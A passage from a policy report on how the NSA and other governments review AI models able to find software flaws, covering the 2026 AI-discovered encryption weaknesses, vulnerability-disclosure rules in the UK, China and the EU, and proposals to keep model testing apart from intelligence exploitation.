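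There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept or exploited a flaw that a model found during a pre-release review. This isn't very reassuring, because any such decision would be classified. If the NSA used one of the charter's exceptions, even most of the review board would learn only that the count of excluded flaws had gone up.

Official statistics are unlikely to show soon whether the agency keeps or uses the flaws that the models find. The government published its disclosure count for the 2023 fiscal year in early 2025. At that pace, the count for the year that ended in September 2026 would appear in early 2028, and the government need not include how the flaws were found.

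## What happened when AI found weaknesses in encryption?

The public knows of one discovery that the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, heard about early and might have wanted to keep secret. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects much of the internet. They told the US government privately, and the NSA published a warning on 2 December.

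### What public-key encryption protects

When a patient opens a hospital's appointment page, anyone on the network between the patient's browser and the hospital's server can intercept the traffic. The two computers need a shared secret key to encrypt it, but they have no private way to exchange one. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each computer a public key that anyone can see and a private key that stays secret. An eavesdropper could in principle calculate the private key from the public one, but doing so should take too long to be practical.

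RSA, one of the two common kinds of public-key cryptography, relies on the difficulty of splitting a number into its prime factors. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but working backwards from 3,233 takes trial and error, and real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long. In the other kind, elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts from a published point on a curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times under a special rule, and publishes the resulting point. An eavesdropper who knows both points still has to find the secret number.

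*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) explains that elliptic curves protect most internet traffic, while RSA is mainly used to prove identity. If RSA were broken, someone on the same network as a patient could pose as the hospital's website and collect passwords. Attackers could also forge software updates and the tokens that let people sign in with a Google account. If elliptic curves were broken, an eavesdropper could read the traffic, including traffic recorded years ago.

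A large enough quantum computer would defeat both kinds, so cryptographers have developed post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but uses different mathematics. This replacement for the weak algorithms already existed before the AI findings. The NSA (2022) had published CNSA 2.0, the requirements for using it on national security systems, four years earlier.

### From summer to December

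The first public account was Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026. It describes two attacks that researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

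The more worrying work stayed private. VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked the companies to stop, according to several news reports, which the agency has disputed. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*).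 VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the research from the companies.

The secret was leaking by 30 November, when the news outlet The Information reported OpenAI's pause and rumours were spreading that someone had broken RSA. Anthropic also published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to anything in use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that people have confused these papers with the private findings.

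On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat", according to the press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office jointly told the public there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move.

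The two messages can both be true, though many readers had trouble reconciling them. A weakness that no criminal can use this month still matters for information that must stay secret for twenty years and for equipment that takes ten years to replace.

The NSA's accompanying guidance was mostly for classified and military networks and their contractors. It told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that are common on ordinary websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agency also wanted operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap algorithms without rebuilding a system, ahead of a CNSA 2.0 deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

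In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and said they had "promptly reported" them (Anthropic, 2026). They said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. But both companies are hurrying to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

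### What was and wasn't broken

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the Go programming language, inferred from the methods the NSA had flagged that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken". These clues suggest elliptic curves more than RSA, but none confirms this.

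Schneier also cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call an algorithm broken once somebody finds an attack that is much faster than the best one known, even if nobody could afford to run it. The standard attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose an attacker had a machine that could do a billion billion of those steps a second:

| Steps the attack needs | Time on that machine |
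|---|---|
| 2^128, the expected strength | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | Two weeks |

An attack that takes 2^100 steps would alarm cryptographers but be useless to a spy, while one that takes 2^80 would be a disaster. The public doesn't know how large an improvement the companies found. VandeHei's account that they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power doesn't settle this, because the power might be used to run an attack or to have models search for a better one.

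Independent experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, called the move to new algorithms a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying that "bank accounts are not being drained". But bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply in price.

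### Why a patch won't fix it

The missing check in the hospital software was a programming mistake, and a few lines of code fixed it. A program that uses a weak encryption algorithm may work exactly as its designers intended, but they overestimated how hard a mathematical problem is to solve. Longer keys may compensate for a mild weakness, but a serious one requires replacing the algorithm.

Both ends of a connection have to support a new encryption method before they can use it. If the hospital's server supports a post-quantum method and a patient's old phone doesn't, the two must use the old method or fail to connect. Hardware is harder to change. The imaginary Linden router accepts an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature. If the signature algorithm is broken, an attacker can forge an update, and if the maker built that algorithm permanently into a chip, the clinic has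 to buy another router.

A new algorithm also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. A medical record sent over the internet in 2024 under an elliptic-curve key will stay exposed no matter how quickly the hospital upgrades its encryption.

A rushed change could also take important systems offline. Soghoian fears an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs, when organisations fixed how their computers handled the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

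### Did early notice work?

In many ways the process worked. The companies looked for weaknesses before releasing their models and reported what they found, and within months the NSA told people what to do about it. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption after the announcement. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the three companies had expected, and that all of them welcomed the guidance. The NSA would be unlikely to tell the world to abandon weak encryption if it wanted to keep exploiting it.

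The NSA also told the public more than NIST, the civilian standards body, did. NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing "the recent research results reported by Anthropic", which were apparently the published lattice papers. It did not discuss the private findings. Soghoian, who has little trust in the NSA, calls the agency the most useful source of technical information in the affair.

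Keeping the method secret is defensible too. A hospital can change algorithms without knowing how the attack works, and publishing the details would teach a foreign intelligence service a great deal. The warning did reveal something, since Valsorda could draw conclusions from the list of methods to avoid, but it was probably still worth issuing.

### The weeks of silence

The timing of the NSA's public warning looks less good. One of Reuters' sources said in early December that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If so, the NSA was worried enough to intervene by about mid-October, roughly seven weeks before it warned the public. It may have known about some of the work since the summer. Around the end of September, NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* still described traditional encryption as protecting networks "today" and named a future quantum computer as the danger. That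 may have been accurate, but it gave readers no hint of a second threat.

Software makers have traditionally had 90 days to fix a flaw because they need time to write a patch. The wait here was shorter, at seven weeks, but the replacement already existed, so a hospital that heard in October could have started planning its move then. Officials may have needed the time to check the findings and agree on their advice. They may also have hoped to wait longer, since the warning came only two days after news of OpenAI's pause got out.

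Both the NSA and CAISI received reports, so at least one civilian office could have objected to a long silence. British officials confirmed on 3 December that they knew of an undisclosed discovery, according to Tsai's collection of press reports, but it isn't clear when they found out. There is no public list of the other governments that had advance notice.

The companies are withholding their exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't measure the delay accurately or tell whether the NSA used the weaknesses in the meantime, for instance on foreign messages it had stored. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had known about them all along. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. If it did know, it learned from the companies' reports mainly that the weaknesses would soon stop being secret.

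Nobody has disclosed whether the Equities Review Board considered the matter. The rules are hard to apply to it because they treat a flaw as public once the product's maker knows about it, and an elliptic curve used in millions of products has no single maker.

### The pause and the "first look"

The request to stop research is harder to defend than the short silence. Stopping may have reduced the risk of theft, but it kept the companies from learning how serious the weaknesses were while everyone else was deciding how urgently to respond. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On that estimate, a pause of nearly two months would use up most of the lead.

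The NSA is considering going further. According to the Reuters report, it has shown the companies proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would give the agency a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result. Some non-American cryptographers could have their own discoveries classified and lose access to them. It is unclear whether the government would make the rules compulsory, or who would enforce them.

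Altman supports letting the government decide "who sees what when", because encryption directly affects national security. Soghoian replies that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. The companies' statement makes much the same point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, which suggests that they agreed to the pause without much enthusiasm.

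Anthropic and OpenAI chose to report their findings and then helped decide what to publish, an arrangement that worked in this case. If the NSA had a right to see results first and could classify them, it would also have much more control over whether a warning was ever published.

### Would the NSA report a router flaw?

If Heron found the Linden flaw on an NSA computer, its developer might never hear of it, and nobody outside the government would notice if the agency said nothing. The encryption weaknesses would have been much harder to keep secret, because at least two companies had found them in their own tests rather than in a government review.

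The NSA also had more reason to warn people about this weakness than about a flaw in a cheap router, because the government's own classified networks depend on encryption. It could tell people to switch to an existing replacement without describing the attack, whereas fixing the Linden requires someone to tell the maker what is wrong. The December warning is therefore only weak evidence that the agency would disclose an ordinary zero-day.

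It is better evidence about how long such a secret can last. Two companies separately found weaknesses, within a few months of each other, in mathematics that experts had studied for decades. They haven't said whether they found the same ones. If they did, anyone with a comparable model could soon have found a weakness that a spy agency was keeping secret.

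## How do other governments handle model review and vulnerabilities?

Britain, China and the European Union leave model testing mainly to civilian bodies, whereas the United States has given its spy agency the central role. A spy agency may also learn of the flaws a model finds without testing it, either from another government department or from reports that software makers are legally required to file.

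### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry that runs no hacking operations. No law requires developers to submit their models to the institute, so Anthropic was free to withhold Mythos 5.1 in September.

The institute has close links with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which does hack. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, ministers said it would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their networks. The NSA's British counterparts reportedly have access to Mythos through the institute, even though the tests are housed in a science ministry.

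If a tester at the institute used Heron to find the flaw in the Linden router, the next step would depend on whom the tester told. GCHQ uses its Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws. The process covers vulnerabilities "known to GCHQ", according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees how British agencies use their spying powers. Telling only the Linden's maker would not set off the process, but asking an NCSC colleague for advice probably would, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

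GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) outlined the process and acknowledged that they keep some flaws secret. A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies examines each flaw. There is also an Equity Board, which brings in other departments as needed, and an oversight committee. The board's chair is usually a senior civil servant from the NCSC who answers to its chief executive, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2019 annual report. The starting assumption is that disclosure serves the national interest. GCHQ reviews its decisions within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. This is as slow as the American review, and AI could make it out of date in the same way.

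In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two reasons for keeping a flaw secret. There might be an overriding intelligence case, or disclosure might make the product's users less safe. The second reason could apply to Linden, which is rarely updated.

SecurityWeek compared the British and American processes and found their principles almost identical, but counted only two agencies, GCHQ and the NCSC, in the British one. That count slightly understates the membership, since other departments can join the board. In its statement *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the presumption of disclosure but objected that nearly all the people deciding came from the intelligence world. The objection is fair, because the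 Commerce Department and Homeland Security have permanent seats on the American board, while a British health official would need an invitation.

Britain has a stronger outside check than the United States. GCHQ's director originally asked the Commissioner to oversee the process, and regulations made that oversight one of the Commissioner's legal functions on 8 December 2022. The Commissioner's office watched a board meeting in 2019. GCHQ still makes the decisions, but an inspector who sees many of them could notice if the board always decided to keep router flaws secret. The American charter doesn't provide for such an inspector.

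Some critics want the NCSC to leave GCHQ. Levy argued that the defenders would then lose their say over which flaws GCHQ keeps. The American board is a partial counterexample, because Homeland Security votes on flaws the NSA finds without being part of the NSA. A separate NCSC could also have a seat where GCHQ's flaws are decided, although it might hear about fewer of them informally.

### China

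Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of the testing checks for forbidden political content, so a model that avoids those subjects could pass even if it were very good at breaking into servers. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese Heron built only for government hackers would not need to register.

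Chinese intelligence officials are also worried about models that can hack. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted the country to soon build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks. If the MSS ran a hacking test as part of that system, China would have the same conflict of interest as the United States, because the ministry also spies on foreign networks.

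China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology already has another source of vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the ministry within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that researchers can't publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and that they can't publish code that shows how to exploit it. Regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after the company failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) confirms that the 48-hour deadline still applies.

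The rule can also apply to flaws that American models find. If Anthropic told the Linden's maker about the router flaw on a Monday, and the maker did business in China, it would have to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry by Wednesday, probably long before it had a patch. Coordinated disclosure can't keep a flaw private if the maker has to report it to a government before fixing it.

Cary and Del Rosso used regulations, membership lists and archived websites to work out where the reports go. The industry ministry shares them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database that gives access to partners including the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. The researchers didn't trace an individual flaw along this route, but their evidence that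 the route exists is good. A router maker that reports flaws to the civilian regulator could therefore be supplying them to a spy agency without knowing it.

The MSS also runs its own vulnerability database. In 2023 it had 151 private companies as partners, and each company in the top tier had to submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the partners supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. They think the ministry "almost certainly" considers using these flaws for hacking. Before the 2021 rule, Moriuchi and Ladd's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (2017) had already found signs that the MSS influenced which flaws the database published and when. According to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to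 boost its cyber capabilities*, their company, Recorded Future, later found that the database had changed publication dates to hide this influence.

The evidence that Chinese hackers use flaws reported under the 2021 rule is less direct. Microsoft called the rule a "likely" cause of a rise in zero-day attacks by groups based in China, but had less than a year of data. CNCERT/CC used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year, but published ten in 2022. The rule could explain some of the fall, since nobody may publish a flaw before a patch is ready. But if the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws, they should have released patches, and the flaws should then have appeared in the database. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its own products and received no reports from others in return. In *China*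 (2024), the security firm Intrinsec also found fewer submissions to the CNCERT/CC database and obscured data in the MSS database, and suspected that the government was exploiting the flaws.

Collecting reports centrally could help defenders too. If Chinese security firms can read the reports, they can update their products to detect attacks before a patch exists. But in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, called the two-day deadline "the most troubling part of the law". Katie Moussouris worried more that other countries would copy it. The Linden's maker might then have to report the same unfixed flaw to a dozen governments.

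China seems to be better at collecting flaws than at fixing them. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) summarises an essay by the journalist Chang Che about a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers used an OpenAI model to find the flaw in August. A week after it became public, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its vulnerable services and China only 4%, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. This is only one flaw, but if others follow the same pattern, China has more to lose than the United States as AI makes flaws easier to find.

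China may also restrict exports of its own tools for finding vulnerabilities. On 16 October two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*; Antipov, 2026, *Великая китайская нейростена. Пекин прячет от мира свои лучшие наработки в кибербезе*). Companies would need permission to export technology that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities automatically, and might not be allowed to export AI that writes and changes malware by itself. The list isn't final, but companies already have to register such exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, because the ministries don't count that as exporting the technology. Lutnick's June letter, by contrast, treated foreigners' use of Claude as an export.

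On 30 November, researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026)).

### The European Union

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also run their own tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave.

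A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so Europeans could use Heron for months before the Commission tested it. But once the Commission opens an evaluation, the developer can't decline, whereas it could in Britain or, at least officially, in the United States. The Commission also has no signals intelligence agency, so it has little to gain by keeping secret a flaw that Heron finds.

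Since 11 September 2026, a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If the Linden's maker learned at noon on Monday that criminals were using the router flaw, it would have to send the authorities an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller report by noon on Thursday. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency and runs the reporting website.

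The maker files its report with one national incident response team, usually in the country where it has its main EU office. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, and ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A report about a router on sale throughout the EU would therefore reach teams in 27 countries.

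In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, security specialists wrote to the EU asking it to reconsider the reporting duty (R Street, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). Computer Weekly quotes their warning that dozens of government agencies would have a real-time database of unfixed flaws. Governments could use it for intelligence or surveillance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*. The digital rights group EFF, which signed the letter, feared that reported flaws would end up in governments' offensive arsenals, and called knowledge of them a "juicy" target for foreign spies. Cary and Del Rosso objected similarly to building a shared American database, three years before Gold Eagle.

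The European reporting duty is much narrower than China's. If Heron finds the Linden flaw and no criminal has used it, the maker doesn't have to report it, so most of Anthropic's backlog would stay off the European list. The list is still attractive to spies, because every flaw on it is known to work in real attacks and many will not have a patch yet. Google's incident responders found that attacks on new flaws now begin an average of seven days before the official fix, according to InternetUA.

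As a safeguard, the act lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases, particularly if the manufacturer asks (European Union, 2024). The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu lists three grounds for delay: the nature of the information, doubts about whether it will stay confidential, and a fault or break-in on the reporting website. Even then, the team doesn't have to delay, and if it does, it must immediately give ENISA its reasons, according to the EU's follow-up regulation.

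This safeguard limits what other countries' teams see, but it doesn't address the first team's ties to its own country's intelligence services, which vary by country. Germany's response team belongs to a civilian agency, while Spain's CCN-CERT, which protects government networks, belongs to the national intelligence service. Each member state decides whether an intelligence service may keep a flaw secret, because national security remains a national responsibility under the EU treaties.

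### Where the separation fails

| | Who tests models | Is testing compulsory? | Who receives reports of flaws | Can an intelligence service keep them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The NSA and CAISI | No, but officials have used other powers to restrict releases | Makers, CISA and Gold Eagle, mostly voluntarily | Yes, usually after a review by ten departments |
| United Kingdom | A civilian institute with links to GCHQ | No | Makers and the NCSC, mostly voluntarily | Yes, under GCHQ's own process, with outside oversight |
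| China | Developers and the internet regulator | Yes, for many public services, but mainly for content | The industry ministry, within 48 hours | Very probably |
| European Union | Developers and, if it chooses, the Commission | Yes, but without approval before release | National teams and ENISA, within 24 hours of learning of an attack | National law decides |

The United States differs from the other governments in which agency tests models, but the Chinese case suggests that this choice isn't the most important one. China's intelligence ministry doesn't run the public model tests, yet it appears to have access to flaws that companies must report to a civilian ministry. In Britain, the science department runs the tests, but the intelligence agencies reportedly still got Mythos.

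A civilian tester removes one problem with the American system. GCHQ has no formal power to decide which models deserve early review, so it can't use that power to get a model before everyone else. The Commission's tests are even further from espionage, though its powers are too new to have much of a record.

A government that wanted to keep a model's findings from spies would also have to control what testers do with them. If a British tester can mention the Linden flaw to a colleague at the NCSC, the institute being in a science department won't determine whether the clinics get a patch.

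## What would keep review separate from exploitation?

Since June, American critics have proposed several changes to the review. Most want it to be fairer to developers or more open to the public. Only some of their proposals would also help get a flaw like the one in the Linden router fixed.

### What outsiders can't check

The NSA's director judges each model against the threshold with no outside check, but does not set that threshold alone. The Treasury and CISA help set it, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST, according to the think tank IAPS. The Federation of American Scientists therefore slightly overstates the director's role when it complains that the director both sets and applies the threshold.

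Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Developers without security clearances may not learn how their own models scored. By contrast, when the government evaluates drugs or cars, it publishes at least some of its criteria and leaves records that courts and independent experts can examine.

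Hickok also says outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to learn the criteria or results. This is nearly true in practice. The administration declined to give Protect Democracy key documents despite a September agreement in the group's lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny reports that the group had also asked for the terms on which AI companies take part in Gold Eagle. None of the 30 withheld records seems to be a separate document setting out those terms, so it is unclear whether companies that submit flaws have any promise about how the government will use them. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

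Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Hickok accepts that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests copying export controls. The government has long published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that trigger those controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise announce that it reviews any model able to break into a defended network unaided, without revealing how it tests for that ability.

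### Did the White House stop CAISI publishing?

CAISI could have given the public a second opinion on the models the NSA reviews. But on 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Journal*'s report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda.

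Later accounts mostly repeat this story. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", but his letter cites the *Journal* as its source (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, the Associated Press went further, reporting in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

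That is too strong, because CAISI appears to have kept publishing. NIST's list of the centre's work includes items on two Chinese models released after the reported instruction, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It also includes advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had reportedly dropped findings on content manipulation from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, which implies that it was still publishing evaluations.

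Officials probably restricted what CAISI publishes about American models, though nobody has released the instruction. The public may have lost less than critics suggest, because most of the model evaluations on NIST's list from before June were also of Chinese models. But the restriction makes it harder for CAISI to disagree publicly with the NSA about a model like Heron.

### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint some of its federally funded research centres as assessors. One centre would test Heron and recommend a grade, and cleared officials would make the final decision. The government already uses a similar process to approve cloud services. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money because their agreements restrict outside work. They already hold defence contracts, which would keep the cost down, but the extra step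 would take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days.

An outside assessor could catch a mistaken grade, or one the NSA had inflated to get early access to a model. That alone wouldn't help the Linden's owners, because the proposal covers only grades, not the flaws testers find. A stricter version would have the research centre run every test and give the NSA only the score, so the agency's hackers would learn of the router flaw only if someone at the centre told them.

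Each of these centres must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The NSA sponsors one of the federation's candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A laboratory that depends on Defense Department money would find it hard to accuse part of that department of hoarding flaws. The Energy Department's laboratories would be a less awkward choice, though several of them do classified weapons work.

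### Who gets the model early

The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. In August, De Mooy reported that roughly 100 organisations had access and found no published criteria for choosing them. If the criteria covered any company whose equipment many clinics rely on, the Linden's maker could apply, and officials would find it harder to exclude it just to protect an exploit.

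Publishing criteria would have few drawbacks, but adding partners would create more places from which Heron could leak. Strict security requirements would reduce that risk but would probably exclude small router makers, whose products most need checking. NIST could instead let those companies send their code to a better-protected partner for scanning.

### Civilians in the lead

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for a stronger civilian tester and compares CAISI unfavourably with its British counterpart. CAISI could run the tests and decide which models are covered, while the NSA advised it on what foreign hackers can already do. The NSA would then no longer control which models get early review or automatically get a month with each one.

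CAISI isn't ready for that job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent director, the Associated Press reports. More money wouldn't solve the problem quickly, because few people can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way and more and more of them work for private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

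CAISI also isn't very independent. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and funding. But that month Trump also chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate the government's AI work, so a civilian tester could still take orders from people with an interest in spying.

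### A wall inside the NSA

Banks have a similar conflict when one department advises on a secret merger while another trades shares. They keep the two departments' staff and files separate and restrict what the departments can tell each other. The NSA could give its model testers their own computers, forbid them to tell the agency's hackers about the flaws they find, and make them wait a year before moving to a hacking job.

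This would prevent the simplest kind of misuse, in which a tester tells a colleague about the Linden. It would also weaken the main reason for using the NSA, which is that the people who write exploits are the best judges of them. Some of them won't want to give up that work to test models, and those who do will gradually get out of practice.

The wall also wouldn't bind the director, who runs both groups. The rules could require the director to record every exception in writing and send a copy to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog.

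### A deadline in the contract

Heron's developer could make the NSA promise, as a condition of access, to report every flaw Heron finds to the maker of the affected software within 30 days. The order, as quoted by Ropes & Gray, already allows for "use, and nondisclosure requirements", so the two sides could agree to this without a new order or law. The VEP charter shouldn't prevent this either, because it lets agencies skip the board when they intend to quickly disclose flaws found through security research.

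The 30 days should start when Heron produces a report, because if they started only when a specialist confirmed the flaw, the NSA could leave reports unread for as long as it liked. But makers don't want thousands of false alarms, so the NSA would have to check the serious reports and delete any it hadn't checked when the review ended. The contract's nondisclosure terms should also exempt flaws in other companies' products, so that the agency couldn't use the terms as an excuse for silence.

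The NSA would probably object that a rule with no exceptions could deprive it of its only way into an important target. That will occasionally be true, but the agency would still have the flaws it finds by other means. A developer that lends out an unreleased model for a safety test can reasonably refuse to let the agency use it as a source of new exploits.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. The developer can't see what Heron finds on government machines, and the NSA won't want to put its classified benchmark on the developer's servers. The two sides could split the work by running the benchmark on government machines and searching real software for vulnerabilities only on the developer's servers. The developer would then have its own copy of the router report and could warn the router's maker itself.

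The NSA could also keep a ledger like Anthropic's and publish a hash of each finding on the day Heron produced it. Once a flaw became public, anyone could see how long the agency had known about it. The hashes wouldn't reveal findings that the NSA had left out, so someone with a clearance would still need to inspect its records.

### Reports and audits

De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would show whether the government was delaying releases. If officials failed to publish them, they would have to tell an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless lawmakers renewed it. To show whether it was withholding software flaws, the government would also have to publish how many flaws the models found, how many it reported to the software's makers,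 and how long that took.

An inspector general could compare the totals with the test logs and examine a sample of the flaws that the agency hadn't reported. This would take little more than the time of a few cleared specialists. But by the time auditors find misuse, spies may already have used the flaw. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office would be better protected because it works for Congress, though it might need a new law to get access to the NSA's most sensitive files.

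Congress could also fund the AI clearinghouse on the condition that no agency uses the reports the clearinghouse collects to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in 2027.

### Putting the process into law

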